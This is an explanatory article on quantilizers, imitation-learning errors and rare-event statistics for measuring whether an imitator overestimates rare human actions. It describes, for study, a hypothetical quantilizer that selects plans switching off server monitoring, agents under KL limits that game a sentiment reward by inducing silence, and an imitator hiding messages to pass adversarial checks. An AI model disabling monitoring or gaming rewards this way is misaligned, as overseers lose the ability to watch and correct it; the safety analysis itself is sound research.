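# Importance sampling and rare-event simulation for checking an imitator's tail probabilities

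## Why does an AI that imitates people need its rare actions checked?

Imitation learning is a branch of machine learning in which a model learns to act by copying human demonstrations, which are records of a situation and what somebody did in it. Language models that learn to continue human-written text are imitators, and so are driving models that learn from logs of human drivers. An imitator can match people closely on common behaviour and still be badly wrong about uncommon behaviour. These errors are hard to notice because neither the people nor the model show the uncommon behaviour often enough for anyone to count it.

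Statisticians and engineers estimate probabilities this small with a group of methods called rare-event simulation. Importance sampling draws samples from an altered distribution in which the rare outcome is common, then weights them to correct for the change. The cross-entropy method searches for a good altered distribution, and splitting reaches the rare outcome through a series of less rare steps. These methods could in principle help to check an imitator against the people it copies, although no published study appears to have run such a check from end to end on human demonstrations.

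Whether a rare error matters depends on how the imitator's output is used. If the model simply acts, an action it wrongly gives a 1 in 10,000 chance will mostly stay rare. It stops being rare once another system generates many candidate actions and keeps the highest-scoring ones.

A context s is the situation or question in which someone chooses an action, and d(s) is how often that context arises naturally. The human distribution H gives the true probability H(a|s) that the people the model copies would take action a in context s. The imitator M assigns that action the probability M(a|s). When the context is fixed, we write H(a) and M(a). Sampling from M takes little compute, and we can usually compute the probability M assigns to anything it produces. We can observe H only through demonstrations, each of which takes somebody's time. A utility score U(a) measures how well an action serves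 a goal that a designer has written down, though the designer may have left things out.

### Choosing from the top of human behaviour

Quantilizers address the problem of what an objective leaves out. Jessica Taylor proposed them in a workshop paper. *New paper*, a 2015 announcement by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that works on AI alignment, outlines her paper and gives the example of a system that must make money on the stock market and has no regard for whether it causes a crash. A maximizer, which takes whatever action scores highest, may well cause one. A quantilizer picks at random from the top-scoring fraction q of the actions people would ordinarily take.

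To define it exactly, take a base distribution P over actions and rank the actions by utility score. Go down the ranking until the actions collected so far hold a total probability of q under P. This slice is the tail set A. The quantilizer Q then chooses within A in proportion to P:

Q(a) = P(a)/q if a is in A, and Q(a) = 0 otherwise.

(If the last action straddles the boundary, it gets only the remaining probability.) With q = 1 the quantilizer is a pure imitator, and as q shrinks towards 0 it becomes a maximizer over the things people sometimes do. For q = 0.01, one can draw a large batch from P and pick at random from the best-scoring 1%. Drawing 100 candidates and keeping the best one is nearly equivalent.

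The guarantee follows in one line. Let c(a) be any cost that is never negative, including costs nobody has thought of, and write C(P) for the expected cost of an action drawn from P. Then

C(Q) = sum over a in A of (P(a)/q)·c(a) ≤ (1/q) · (sum over all a of P(a)·c(a)) = C(P)/q.

A 0.01-quantilizer's expected cost is therefore at most 100 times that of acting straight from its base distribution, whatever c is. No other rule that satisfies this bound for every possible c gets a higher expected score. If a rule gave some action a probability above P(a)/q, a cost that fell entirely on that action would break the bound. Each action's probability can therefore be at most P(a)/q, and the expected score is highest when the rule assigns these maximum probabilities from the top of the ranking down until they total 1.

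Even with a perfect base, the guarantee covers only one decision. Two separate choices at q = 1/8 can, in the worst case, multiply the expected harm from a bad combination by 64. The guarantee also assumes that every hidden effect is harmful. If ordinary human actions carry large hidden harms offset by equally large hidden benefits, the filter may keep the harms and drop the benefits. Carey (2019) proved in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* that the guarantee disappears when the hidden part of the reward can be arbitrarily good as well as arbitrarily bad.

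Carey also tested the idea on human play in three simulated tasks: a car stuck between two hills, a hopping robot and a pinball game. Each task had an explicit score that agents could raise by cheating. Agents that maximized the score cheated in all three tasks, and the quantilizers did better than those agents by the true measure. A quantilizer clearly beat plain imitation only in the hopping task, at q = 0.01. Quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation in the other two tasks, including pinball, the only task where the guarantee applied. Carey points to two gaps between theory and practice: the algorithm has access only to samples from the base distribution, and the trained quantilizer only approximates the ideal one.

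His method was to filter the human demonstrations first and then imitate what was left. This is safe in that every example in the filtered set is something a person did, but it needs a lot of data. The top 1% of his 3,835 hopping trajectories is only about 38. The obvious way around the shortage is to imitate first and filter afterwards, because sampling from a model takes little compute. *Quantilizers and Generative Models*, a forum post, treats this as the natural construction and proposes using a language model of human writing as the base, then sampling from it repeatedly to find the best answers. The base distribution is then M instead of H.

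### What an imperfect base does to the guarantee

With M as the base, the inequality above still holds in the form C(Q) ≤ C(M)/q. This compares the quantilizer with the imitator, but we want to compare it with people.

The missing step is a short derivation, not a result from the literature. Suppose M exceeds H by at most a factor r₀ on every action outside some event B. An event here is a class of actions that one can describe, such as "plans that involve deleting a file". Inside B nothing limits the excess. Let c_max be the largest possible cost. Split the sum for C(M) in two. Outside B, replace M(a) by r₀·H(a), which can only make the sum larger. Inside B, replace every cost by c_max. The result is

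C(Q) ≤ (r₀/q)·C(H) + (M(B)/q)·c_max.

The first term is the old guarantee with some slack. The second depends only on the imitator's probabilities and a largest possible cost, so it doesn't shrink when people do B less often or take more care. The original guarantee didn't need a largest possible cost, because when people avoid catastrophes, C(H) is small even if catastrophes are immensely costly. Once M is wrong on B, that protection is gone, and the bound is finite only if there is a cap on how bad B can be.

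Underestimates do much less harm than overestimates, because if M gives an action less probability than people do, the upper limit M(a)/q on how often the quantilizer takes it is also lower. The main concern is therefore overestimation, measured by the ratio r = M(B)/H(B) for events B inside the tail set.

In a made-up example, a system maintains a company's servers, and its utility score is higher when fewer alerts arrive the next morning. B is the class of plans that switch off the monitoring. These plans rank highest because there are no alerts without monitoring. Engineers choose such a plan once in 10 million times, so H(B) = 1/10,000,000. The imitator's model of engineers is slightly wrong and gives M(B) = 1/10,000, so r = 1,000. The quantilizer uses q = 0.01.

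| | Perfect imitator | Flawed imitator |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of B when the imitator acts directly | 1 in 10 million | 1 in 10,000 |
| Chance of B after quantilizing at q = 0.01 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 100 |
| Chance of B at least once in 100 decisions | about 1 in 1,000 | about 63% |

Dividing by q raises the probability from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100. This is easier to picture in the version that draws 100 candidates and keeps the best. Each candidate has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being a plan to switch off the monitoring, so the chance that the batch contains such a plan is about 1 in 100, and whenever it does, that plan is the one selected.

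Suppose B does a million units of damage and everything else does none. The human's expected damage is then 0.1 units per decision. A quantilizer's expected damage is up to 10 units with a perfect base, but 10,000 with the flawed imitator as its base. Someone who tested the imitator by reading a thousand of its plans would most likely have seen nothing wrong.

The comparison assumes that H is a safe standard. A commenter under the forum post doubted this, and expected unsafe training data to cause more trouble than the statistics of filtering. That may well be right for text from the open internet. Unsafe data is less of a worry when the designers have reason to trust the demonstrators' conduct. It is also a separate problem, because an imitator can take a rare action more often than the people it imitates, whether or not they were good models.

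### Why training leaves the error in place

It is natural to expect that enough training would remove a thousandfold error. The usual training objective gives little reason to think so.

Most imitators train on log loss. For each demonstration the model incurs a penalty of −log M(a|s), where a is what the person did. Averaged over human behaviour, this penalty equals a constant that the model cannot change plus the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from H to M:

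KL(H‖M) = sum over a of H(a)·log(H(a)/M(a)).

The sum weights each action by its human probability, so it grows a great deal when the model neglects an action that people take often. Actions that people hardly ever take add hardly anything, whatever probability the model gives them. Probability wasted on B increases the sum only by leaving slightly less for other actions.

In the server example, if M is right about everything except the total probability of B, then KL(H‖M) is about 0.0001 nats per decision (a nat is the unit of information based on natural logarithms). The figure would be almost the same if people never did B at all. A difference this small would be invisible on a training curve. The data would not correct the error either, because a million demonstrations would contain, on average, only a tenth of one example of B. A comparison by direct counting would need far more demonstrations.

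Log-loss training puts no limit on the reverse divergence, KL(M‖H), which averages over the model's behaviour. If people never do B and the model sometimes does, KL(M‖H) is infinite while KL(H‖M) stays tiny. Even if someone could measure KL(M‖H), a small value would not show that the model's rare actions are safe. In the server example it is also tiny, about 0.0006 nats, because it is still an average and B is rare under both distributions.

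A wider family of measures makes the mismatch plain. The Rényi divergence of order α between distributions P and R is

D_α(P‖R) = (1/(α−1)) · log of the average, over a drawn from P, of (P(a)/R(a))^(α−1).

The Rényi divergence D_α(P‖R) becomes the KL divergence as α approaches 1, and the logarithm of the largest ratio P(a)/R(a) as α goes to infinity. A system that maximizes its score minus a penalty on the order-infinity divergence from its base is a quantilizer. A system with a KL penalty instead multiplies each base probability by an exponential of the score, so there is no fixed limit on how much it can favour a single action. The quantilizer's guarantee carries over from M to people only if D_∞(M‖H) is small. Training reduces D_1(H‖M), which has the arguments in the opposite order and takes an average rather than a maximum. In the example, D_∞(M‖H) is at least log 1,000, or 6.9 nats,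 while D_1(H‖M) is 0.0001.

Adversarial training, in which a second model tries to tell the imitator's answers from human ones, catches some of these failures but misses others. *Safe training procedures for human-imitators*, an entry on the AI alignment wiki Arbital, compares it with log-probability scoring, using a Sudoku puzzle that people always solve and the imitator cannot. The second model can expose the failure by checking the grid. A log-probability score reveals it less readily, because it is hard to tell from the score whether a model is bad in an absolute sense. But adversarial training would pass an imitator that hides messages in convincing pictures, since the second model could not detect them. The second model also could not flag B until B appeared in a sample, which would seldom happen at 1 in 10,000.

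### The formal case against trusting an imitator

*RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) proves theorems that formalize this worry. It considers reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns to collect reward, with a limit on the agent's KL divergence from a base policy. Developers fine-tune language models in roughly this way. The limit resembles quantilizing, because a quantilizer at level q has a KL divergence of exactly log(1/q) from its base, which is 4.6 nats at q = 0.01.

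They first observe that an agent can be close to an imitator, and the imitator close to a trusted person, without the agent being close to the person. Suppose the person never takes some action, but the imitator and the agent both take it with a small probability ε/2. Then the agent is at distance zero from the imitator, and the imitator is within ε of the person in the direction that training measures, but the agent's divergence from the person is infinite.

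The main theorem explains why a good imitator would overestimate the probability of odd behaviour. It concerns an ideal Bayesian imitator, which weighs every computable hypothesis about the demonstrator and gives more prior weight to those with shorter programs. Any hypothesis that fits the data has a twin that makes the same predictions until some event E that has never happened, and from then on predicts that the demonstrator will pursue high reward by any means. The twin's program is longer by Δ bits, roughly the length needed to describe E, the reward function and a target reward, so its prior weight is at least 2^−Δ times the original's. Because the two make identical predictions until E happens, no amount of earlier data changes this ratio. When E happens, the imitator must therefore still give the twin at least that fraction of the original's weight, which an agent under a KL limit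 can exploit.

More demonstrations help only because simple events occur in them, so the events that remain unprecedented take longer to describe. Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest unprecedented event grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity.

How much this matters depends on how hard the agent optimizes. Real descriptions would take more than a handful of bits. If Δ were 100, the twin's share could be as low as 2^−100, and a quantilizer at q = 0.01 would still leave it negligible. An agent with a KL budget of 70 nats, however, could adopt the twin's policy outright. So on its own, the theorem matters mainly for strong optimizers. For mild ones, the danger comes from the cruder errors of actual trained models, and the size of those errors has to be measured.

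In the paper's one experiment on that, an agent plays a teacher who chats with a student. Mixtral-8x7B, an open-weight language model without chat training, writes the student's lines and serves as the base policy. A sentiment classifier scores each student reply from 0 to 1, and the score is the agent's reward. The researchers fixed a KL budget for the whole 256-token conversation, 10 nats in some runs and 20 in others, and built the agent so that it could not exceed it.

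The agents learned to say nothing. When the teacher is silent, the student tends to be silent too, and an empty reply scores a neutral 0.5. The 20-nat agent used many of its nats in the first few turns to establish mutual silence, then needed almost no more to maintain it. It also dropped the blank lines between turns to fit in more replies. The 10-nat agent did the same less reliably. Comparing transcripts, GPT-3.5 preferred the untuned base model to the 20-nat agent 88.7% of the time and to the 10-nat agent 84.7% of the time.

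An agent with a budget of 10 nats can always show some behaviour only if the base model gives that behaviour a probability of at least e^−10, or about 1 in 22,000. Cohen and colleagues find it implausible that even 1 in 22,000 real teachers would keep meeting a remark like "I didn't want to bother you" with silence, so they conclude that the base model overestimates this behaviour. They are probably right, but they are guessing about H, since nobody counted what teachers do. The 10-nat agent was also silent only part of the time, which makes the lower bound on the base model's probability weaker. Cohen and colleagues also acknowledge that silence was a simple behaviour for reasons unrelated to its high reward, so the experiment does not test one step of the theory. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Hutter and colleagues, 2025), the peer-reviewed version in the 2025 proceedings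 of the Conference on Uncertainty in Artificial Intelligence, draws the same conclusions in its abstract.

### Imitators that ask for help

As a remedy, Cohen and colleagues propose an imitator that keeps a set of the most credible hypotheses about the demonstrator and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them assigns. Where the hypotheses disagree, these probabilities add up to less than 1, and with the remaining probability the imitator stops and asks a person for help. If the set contains the true hypothesis, then M(a) ≤ H(a) for every action, so in the bound above r₀ becomes 1 and the second term vanishes. A suitable setting makes this condition as likely as one wishes. Requests for help also become rare over time, because the sum over all time of the cube of the probability of asking is finite.

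However, nobody knows how to compute such an imitator, even approximately. An ensemble of models is the obvious substitute, but the authors hesitate to endorse one where mistakes could be catastrophic, because it may not include the hypothesis that matters.

Later work also relies on a mentor. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) gives an algorithm for environments in which some mistakes are permanent. Its shortfall in reward and the number of questions it asks the mentor both grow more slowly than the time it spends acting, so it gradually becomes self-sufficient. Ebtekar and Cohen (2026), in *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*, describe an agent that is not tied to an imitator. It earns rewards between 0 and 1, but its model allows for rewards as low as some large negative number −L. Long experience of good rewards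 makes it cautious about anything new, and it hands control to a mentor whenever its predicted value falls to −1 or below. Ebtekar and Cohen prove that the agent's own optimizing policy never causes a simple, unprecedented event before a mentor has done so. No computer could run this idealized agent exactly, and it needs a safe mentor available for as long as it operates. Neither design repairs an imitator already trained on log loss, so M(B)/H(B) still has to be measured for such a model.

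## How many human demonstrations would a direct comparison need?

The simplest way to measure M(B)/H(B) is to collect fresh demonstrations, count how many fall in B, and compare that share with the imitator's probability of B. Nearly all of the effort goes into estimating H(B). The figures below are derived from long-established statistical formulas for how many samples such a count needs. They use the server example, where plans that switch off the monitoring have M(B) = 1 in 10,000 and H(B) = 1 in 10 million.

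### Counting rare events

Suppose an event has probability p, and k out of n independent demonstrations contain it. The natural estimate of p is k/n, with a standard error of √(p(1−p)/n). For a rare event that number always looks small, so the useful measure is the relative error, which is the standard error divided by p:

relative error = √((1−p)/(np)) ≈ 1/√(np).

The product np is the expected number of sightings. A relative error of 10% therefore takes about 100 sightings, however rare the event is. *Rare Event Simulation* (2015) rearranges the formula to show that a relative error of δ requires n = 1/(pδ²) samples. Estimating H(B) to within 10% in the server example would take a billion demonstrations. A million would most likely include no cases, giving an estimate of zero. That estimate would be off by only 1 in 10 million, but *Over-Conservativeness of Variance-Based Efficiency Criteria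 and Probabilistic Efficiency in Rare-Event Simulation* (2021) treats such an answer as a substantial error, because an estimate of a tiny probability is only meaningful if its error is small relative to that probability.

A count of zero still puts an upper bound on the event's probability p. The probability that the event appears in none of n demonstrations is (1−p)ⁿ, or roughly e^(−np), which falls to 5% when np reaches about 3. If n demonstrations contain no such event, then p is at most about 3/n, with 95% confidence. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended this "rule of three", for any n above 30, to surgeons who reported operations with no complications.

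Under the same rule, it takes a very large amount of test driving to show that self-driving cars are safe. Kalra and Paddock concluded in *Driving to Safety*, a RAND Corporation report, that test driving alone cannot supply enough evidence about deaths and injuries. By RAND's figures, summarized in *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles*, cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a failure to show with 95% confidence that they cause at most 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, which is 3 divided by 275 million.

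### Tail sets, events and single actions

Counting works best for the whole tail set A, because its probability under M is q by construction. For each context, a tester samples M many times, finds the utility score that only 1% of the samples exceed, and checks whether a person's action in the same context exceeds it too. One demonstration per context is enough, because if M imitates correctly, the person's action has a 1% chance of exceeding the threshold in every context. Among 10,000 demonstrations, the tester would then expect about 100 above the threshold, with a standard error of 10. If only 20 exceed it, M gives the tail set as a whole about five times the probability that people do.

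The suspect event B has a hundredth of that probability under M, so the same 10,000 demonstrations would contain one case on average if M were right. Kaur (2026) works through this arithmetic in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* for tests in which people try to provoke harmful output from a model. An event with a true rate of 1 in 10,000 has a 36.8% chance of not appearing in 10,000 trials, and it takes 29,956 trials to bring that chance down to 5%. About 30,000 demonstrations without B would therefore be enough to reject M(B) = 1/10,000 at the usual 5% level. At ten minutes each, they would take 5,000 hours, though a tester can reduce this by choosing contexts in which B is more likely.

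If H(B) is 1 in 10 million, a run of 30,000 demonstrations will contain no cases of B 99.7% of the time, so the test almost always detects an error that large. It detects small errors much less often. If people did B half as often as M predicts, only 22% of runs would contain no cases of B.

These figures also assume that the demonstrations are independent, which they won't be if the same engineers supply many of them. The standard correction, which Kaur applies to families of similar test prompts, also works for people. Suppose 1,200 engineers supply 25 demonstrations each, and demonstrations from the same engineer have a correlation of 0.1. The correction divides the sample size by 1 + (25 − 1) × 0.1 = 3.4, so the 30,000 demonstrations are equivalent to only about 8,800 independent ones. This is an approximation, but any positive correlation makes an empty run more likely and therefore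 weaker evidence.

An imitator can pass the comparison for A and fail the one for B. Suppose M is right about everything in the tail set except the monitoring plans. Then H(A) is about 0.99% instead of 1%, and the tester expects 99 human cases instead of 100, with a standard error of ten. Yet a quantilizer built on this imitator switches off the monitoring in 1 decision out of 100. A tester would need a million demonstrations even to make the expected difference in the tail-set count as large as its standard error, over thirty times as many as the count for B needs.

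Larger errors can also go undetected, because errors in opposite directions cancel. If half of A's probability under M belonged to plans that no engineer would write, and M gave the other plans in A half their true probability, the tester would still count about 100.

At the other extreme is the comparison for one specific action. A plan written by a language model may run to several hundred words, and M reports its exact probability, which might be 1 in 10²⁰⁰. There is nothing to compare this with, because no engineer will ever write the same plan again. *Evaluating n-Gram Novelty of Language Models Using Rusty-DAWG* (2024) gives an idea of how quickly repetition disappears. When Pythia, a family of language models, generated text, 93% of its ten-word sequences did not occur in its training data. Sequences of more than four words were newer still in recent human writing. (The "words" here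 may be pieces of words.)

LeBrun, Sordoni and O'Donnell (2022), in *Evaluating Distributional Distortion in Neural Language Modeling*, had to replace people with a model to compare the probabilities of single sentences. They trained a GPT-2 model on 1.5 million sentences of web text and treated its output as the true language, which gave them the exact probability of every sentence. They then trained other models on a million sentences from it. The new models underestimated the probability of sentences drawn from the language, most severely the rare ones. An average underestimate is inevitable, since the average log ratio of the model's probability to the true probability equals minus the KL divergence. The models also tended to overestimate the probability of garbled sentences, which is more worrying for a quantilizer. Sampling more of the true language would hardly have revealed this,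 because garbled sentences seldom occur in it.

### Why no sample size settles every ratio

Bounding the ratio for all events at once would be more reassuring. The quantilizer's guarantee depends on this bound, D_∞(M‖H). Researchers have studied nearly the same problem in differential privacy, a standard for protecting personal data. It requires that changing one person's record never multiplies the probability of any output by more than a fixed factor. Verifying this means bounding the largest ratio between the probabilities that two distributions give the same output.

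Gilbert and McMillan (2018) proved in *Property Testing for Differential Privacy* that no finite number of samples is enough. Their proof needs only two possible outputs, one of them with a probability of about e^(−A) or less. The ratio on that rare output may be harmless or enormous, and telling which takes at least on the order of e^A/A samples, where A can be arbitrarily large. Gorla, Jalouzot and colleagues (2022) proved in *On the (Im)Possibility of Estimating Various Notions of Differential Privacy* that the largest ratio also cannot be estimated, at any level of precision or confidence, without assumptions about the distributions. Estimation becomes possible if the distributions are smooth, meaning that similar outputs have similar probabilities. That is implausible for server plans, because changing one word in a command can turn routine maintenance into a shutdown of the monitoring.

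These theorems assume that both distributions are unknown, whereas we can compute M. Even so, if M gives an action probability ε, we need about 3/ε demonstrations to establish that people take it less often, and ε is extremely small for any single long plan. We can test an event such as "plans that switch off the monitoring" because it pools a vast number of individual plans into a class that M produces often enough to matter.

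### Refuting an imitator and certifying one

Even for a well-chosen event B, finding no occurrences in the human demonstrations can show that the imitator is wrong but not that it is right. If B never occurs in n demonstrations, we can bound H(B) above by 3/n, so r is at least n·M(B)/3. This gives no upper limit on r, because H(B) could be zero. Medical researchers have the same difficulty when they compare the risks of two groups and one group has no cases. Möller and Ahrenfeldt (2021), in *Estimating Relative Risk When Observing Zero Events*, recommend one-sided intervals here. They also note that the estimated ratio is infinite when the group without cases is in the denominator, as H(B) is in r.

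The table below shows what a tester could conclude from 100,000 demonstrations when M(B) is 1 in 10,000. If the imitator is correct, the human demonstrations will contain 10 cases of B on average. Each limit holds separately with 95% confidence.

| Human cases of B | r is at least | r is at most |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.3 | no limit |
| 1 | 2.1 | 195 |
| 3 | 1.3 | 12 |
| 10 | 0.6 | 1.8 |

To certify that M exaggerates the probability of B by less than a factor of two, the tester has to see engineers do B (switch off the monitoring) about ten times, at roughly the rate M predicts. A long run of human behaviour without B therefore counts against the imitator, whereas in the red-team tests that Kaur analyses, a run without failures counts in the model's favour.

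In the server example, the tester will almost certainly see no cases in 100,000 demonstrations and conclude only that r is at least 3.3, when it is really 1,000. Raising that lower limit to 100 would take 3 million demonstrations with no cases. This may not matter much, since a developer who knows that M makes a dangerous event too likely already has enough reason to fix it.

Certification takes the most demonstrations for the imitators that most deserve it. If M also gave B a probability of 1 in 10 million, showing that r is below 2 would take around 100 million demonstrations. The ratio matters less in that case, because the bound on the quantilizer's expected cost contains the term (M(B)/q)·c_max, which a small enough M(B) keeps low whatever people do. M(B) can be estimated without any human demonstrations.

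### Naming events before looking

All of this assumes that the tester chose B without looking at the human data. Someone who looks first can always define a class of plans that people happened not to produce. Suppose M is perfect and 1,000 different classes of plan each have a probability of 1 in 10,000. Each class then has a 5% chance of not appearing in 30,000 demonstrations, so about 50 will be missing. Any one of them, presented alone, would seem to refute M.

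The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the permitted chance of a false alarm by the number of events tested. With m events and a total error rate of 5%, zero sightings contradict M(B) only after about ln(m/0.05)/M(B) demonstrations. When M(B) is 1 in 10,000, this gives:

- 30,000 demonstrations for one event
- 76,000 for 100 events
- 99,000 for 1,000 events.

The same demonstrations serve for every event, so testing a thousand events takes only about 3.3 times as many demonstrations as testing one. Colombi, Beraha and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design*, point out that reducing this number further by correcting only for the classes that turned out to be missing breaks the guarantee, because the data then determine which tests are run. They construct a valid bound that adapts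 to the data and is often tighter than Bonferroni's. They also prove that when the number of classes is unlimited, no useful bound can be fixed before the data are collected.

A tester cannot include every event. *Statistical Quantification of Differential Privacy* (2021) notes that the number of possible events doubles with each additional output. Twenty possible actions give more than a million events, for which a Bonferroni correction would require about 169,000 demonstrations. For free text the number would be impractically large, so the tester has to choose a shortlist of events.

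Ding, Wang and colleagues (2018), in *Detecting Violations of Differential Privacy*, use experiments to choose which event to test. Their program tries many events on one batch of runs, picks the one that looks most like a violation, and tests it again on a fresh batch. Fresh batches are much harder to collect from people than from software, so with an imitator the tester can instead read M's own high-scoring plans and list whatever looks alarming before collecting any demonstrations. The demonstrations should also be new to M. In an experiment by LeBrun and colleagues, a model came to match the true probabilities of its training sentences almost perfectly while still underestimating the probabilities of sentences it had not seen.

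A tester also needs to fix the sample size in advance. Suppose they plan 30,000 demonstrations, see one case of B, and extend the run to 47,000, where seeing only one case would still contradict M. Each sample size has a 5% error rate on its own, but a tester who extends the run this way will reject a correct imitator about 7.6% of the time.

In *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems*, Li, Hays and colleagues (2026) avoid the stopping problem with a bound that stays valid however often the tester checks it. The bound applies to the total probability that a system's next output contains a kind of failure not yet seen in testing, so it also covers events nobody thought to list. They tried the method on records of real coding agents. Applied to samples from M, it could show how complete a shortlist is, but it would provide no information about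 H. A quantilizer can multiply the probability of unlisted failures by up to 1/q, so keeping them below 1% of decisions at q = 0.01 requires a bound below 1 in 10,000. That takes at least 30,000 samples from M, even if none contains a failure, and someone or something has to judge every one.

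## How does importance sampling estimate a rare probability?

Estimating M(B) takes computing time instead of people's time, but some events are too rare to estimate by counting, even with a computer. Measuring a probability of 1 in a billion to within 10% would take 100 billion samples. Importance sampling can do it with far fewer. Physicists first used it around 1950 to estimate how often nuclear particles get through a shield.

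### The estimator and its error

The distribution we draw from is the proposal distribution, g. The imitator's probability of B is the sum of M(a) over the actions in B, and multiplying and dividing each term by g(a) leaves that sum unchanged:

M(B) = sum over a in B of M(a) = sum over a in B of g(a) · (M(a)/g(a)).

The last expression is an average over actions drawn from g, where each action in B contributes M(a)/g(a) and every other action contributes zero. The ratio w(a) = M(a)/g(a) is the importance weight. To estimate M(B), we draw n actions from g, add the weights of those in B, and divide by n.

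This estimate is unbiased, meaning that over many repetitions it averages exactly M(B), whichever g we choose. The one condition is that g must give some probability to every action in B that M can produce. If it leaves some out, they never appear in the samples and the estimate is too low on average. *Advanced Simulation Methods*, a set of Oxford lecture notes, asks for more: g must cover everything the target distribution can produce, inside B or not. The same samples can then serve for any event. (Drawing a fixed share of the samples from M itself is one way to guarantee this.)

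The choice of g does affect how much the estimate varies from one repetition to the next. Its variance is

(1/n) · [(sum over a in B of M(a)²/g(a)) − M(B)²].

Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, split this into two parts. Divided by M(B)², their formula gives the squared relative error:

(relative error)² = (1/n) · [(1 − g(B))/g(B) + χ²/g(B)].

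The first part is large when samples from g rarely fall in B. The second depends on how unevenly g has raised the probabilities of the actions in B. χ² is the chi-squared divergence between M and g within B, which is the average of (M(a|B)/g(a|B) − 1)² over the actions in B that g produces. It is zero when g has multiplied the probability of every action in B by the same factor. A good proposal therefore has to make B common without much changing the relative probabilities of the actions in B.

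### Ten steps, eight of them bold

Suppose an agent takes ten steps, each of them bold with probability 0.1 and otherwise cautious. B is the event that eight or more steps are bold. This is a made-up case, simple enough to check by hand:

M(B) = 45 × 0.1⁸ × 0.9² + 10 × 0.1⁹ × 0.9 + 0.1¹⁰ = 3.736 × 10⁻⁷.

There are 45 ways to place eight bold steps among ten, and 10 ways to place nine. The event happens about once in 2.7 million runs, so a thousand ordinary runs would almost certainly contain no examples of it.

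Now suppose the agent is bold with probability 0.8 at every step. Each bold step multiplies the run's weight by 0.1/0.8, or 1/8, and each cautious step multiplies it by 0.9/0.2, or 4.5. A run with eight bold steps and two cautious ones has a weight of (1/8)⁸ × 4.5², which is about 1.2 in a million. The table shows what a thousand runs would contain on average.

| Bold steps | Number of runs | Weight of each run | Total weight |
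|---|---|---|---|
| 7 or fewer | 322 | counts as zero | 0 |
| 8 | 302 | 1.207 × 10⁻⁶ | 3.645 × 10⁻⁴ |
| 9 | 268 | 3.353 × 10⁻⁸ | 0.090 × 10⁻⁴ |
| 10 | 107 | 9.313 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 0.001 × 10⁻⁴ |

The weights add up to 3.736 × 10⁻⁴. Dividing by 1,000 gives 3.736 × 10⁻⁷, the exact answer. A real batch of runs would differ a little from these averages, by an amount the variance formula estimates. The sum of M(a)²/g(a) over B is 4.403 × 10⁻¹³, and M(B)² is 1.396 × 10⁻¹³. Subtracting gives the variance of a single run's contribution, 3.007 × 10⁻¹³, and its square root is 5.48 × 10⁻⁷. Dividing by √1,000 gives a standard error of 1.73 × 10⁻⁸, or 4.6% of M(B). Plain sampling would need 1.24 billion runs to reach the same standard error.

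About four fifths of the remaining variance comes from the uneven weights. More than half the runs that reach B have nine or ten bold steps, yet together these runs supply only 2.4% of the total. Making the agent bolder would put more runs in B and still make the estimate worse:

| Chance of a bold step under g | Share of runs in B | Relative error from 1,000 runs |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 (plain sampling) | 1 in 2.7 million | about 5,200% |
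| 0.5 | 5.5% | 14% |
| 0.8 | 68% | 4.6% |
| 0.95 | 99% | 11% |

At 0.95 nearly every run reaches B, but few do so with exactly eight bold steps, the number the ordinary agent nearly always takes when it reaches B. Those few runs have large weights, so the estimate depends heavily on how many of them are sampled. In harder problems this can ruin the estimate. Owen (2018) notes in *Monte Carlo* that importance sampling can make an intractable problem easy but can also give infinite variance.

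A value of 0.8 works nearly as well here as the best single fixed probability. It was easy to guess because the event is defined as eight steps out of ten. For most events the right change is much less obvious, and the cross-entropy method is one way to search for it.

### Why the ideal proposal is out of reach

The relative error would be zero if every sample fell in B and g kept the relative probabilities that M gives to the actions there. That proposal is the target restricted to the event:

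g*(a) = M(a)/M(B) if a is in B, and g*(a) = 0 otherwise.

Every sample from g* has the same weight, M(a)/g*(a) = M(B), so a single draw would give the exact answer. But computing that weight requires knowing M(B), the probability we want to estimate. We could draw from g* without knowing M(B) by running the ordinary agent and discarding every run outside B, but that would take an average of 2.7 million runs for each one kept, and we still couldn't compute its weight.

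In the ten-step case, the ideal agent's first step is bold with probability 0.80. After two cautious steps, it is always bold, because a third cautious step would put B out of reach. After eight bold steps, it goes back to being bold with probability 0.1. To find these probabilities, we need the chance of ending in B from every position along the way, including the starting position, where that chance is M(B) itself.

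This example has few positions to consider because only the number of bold steps so far matters. With text, each different beginning is a separate position. Yang and colleagues point out that GPT-2 Small, a 2019 language model with a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens (words or pieces of words), can write about 10⁴⁷ different ten-token sequences.

The ideal is still useful to aim for. In *Optimality in importance sampling*, a survey by Llorente and Martino (2025), the best proposal is the one whose estimate has the least variance, and a proposal close enough to it beats sampling from the target directly. The ten-step agent with a fixed probability of 0.8 is crude by comparison, because it ignores what happened in earlier steps, but it still reduces the number of runs needed by a factor of more than a million.

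### What we have to be able to compute

For each sample, we need to know whether it falls in B, how likely it was under g, and how likely it would have been under M. Both probabilities are easy to get from a language model, because it generates one token at a time and computes a probability for each. The probability of a whole plan is the product of its token probabilities, so the weight is a product of ratios, one per token, just as the ten-step weights were products of 1/8s and 4.5s. The probabilities under M must come from M as the system will use it, including any setting that makes its choices more or less random.

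Some models write out their reasoning before they answer. The probability of the answer alone is then a sum over every line of reasoning that could have led to it, and there are far too many to add up. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) proposes treating the reasoning and the answer as one sample and weighting them together, even if B depends only on the answer.

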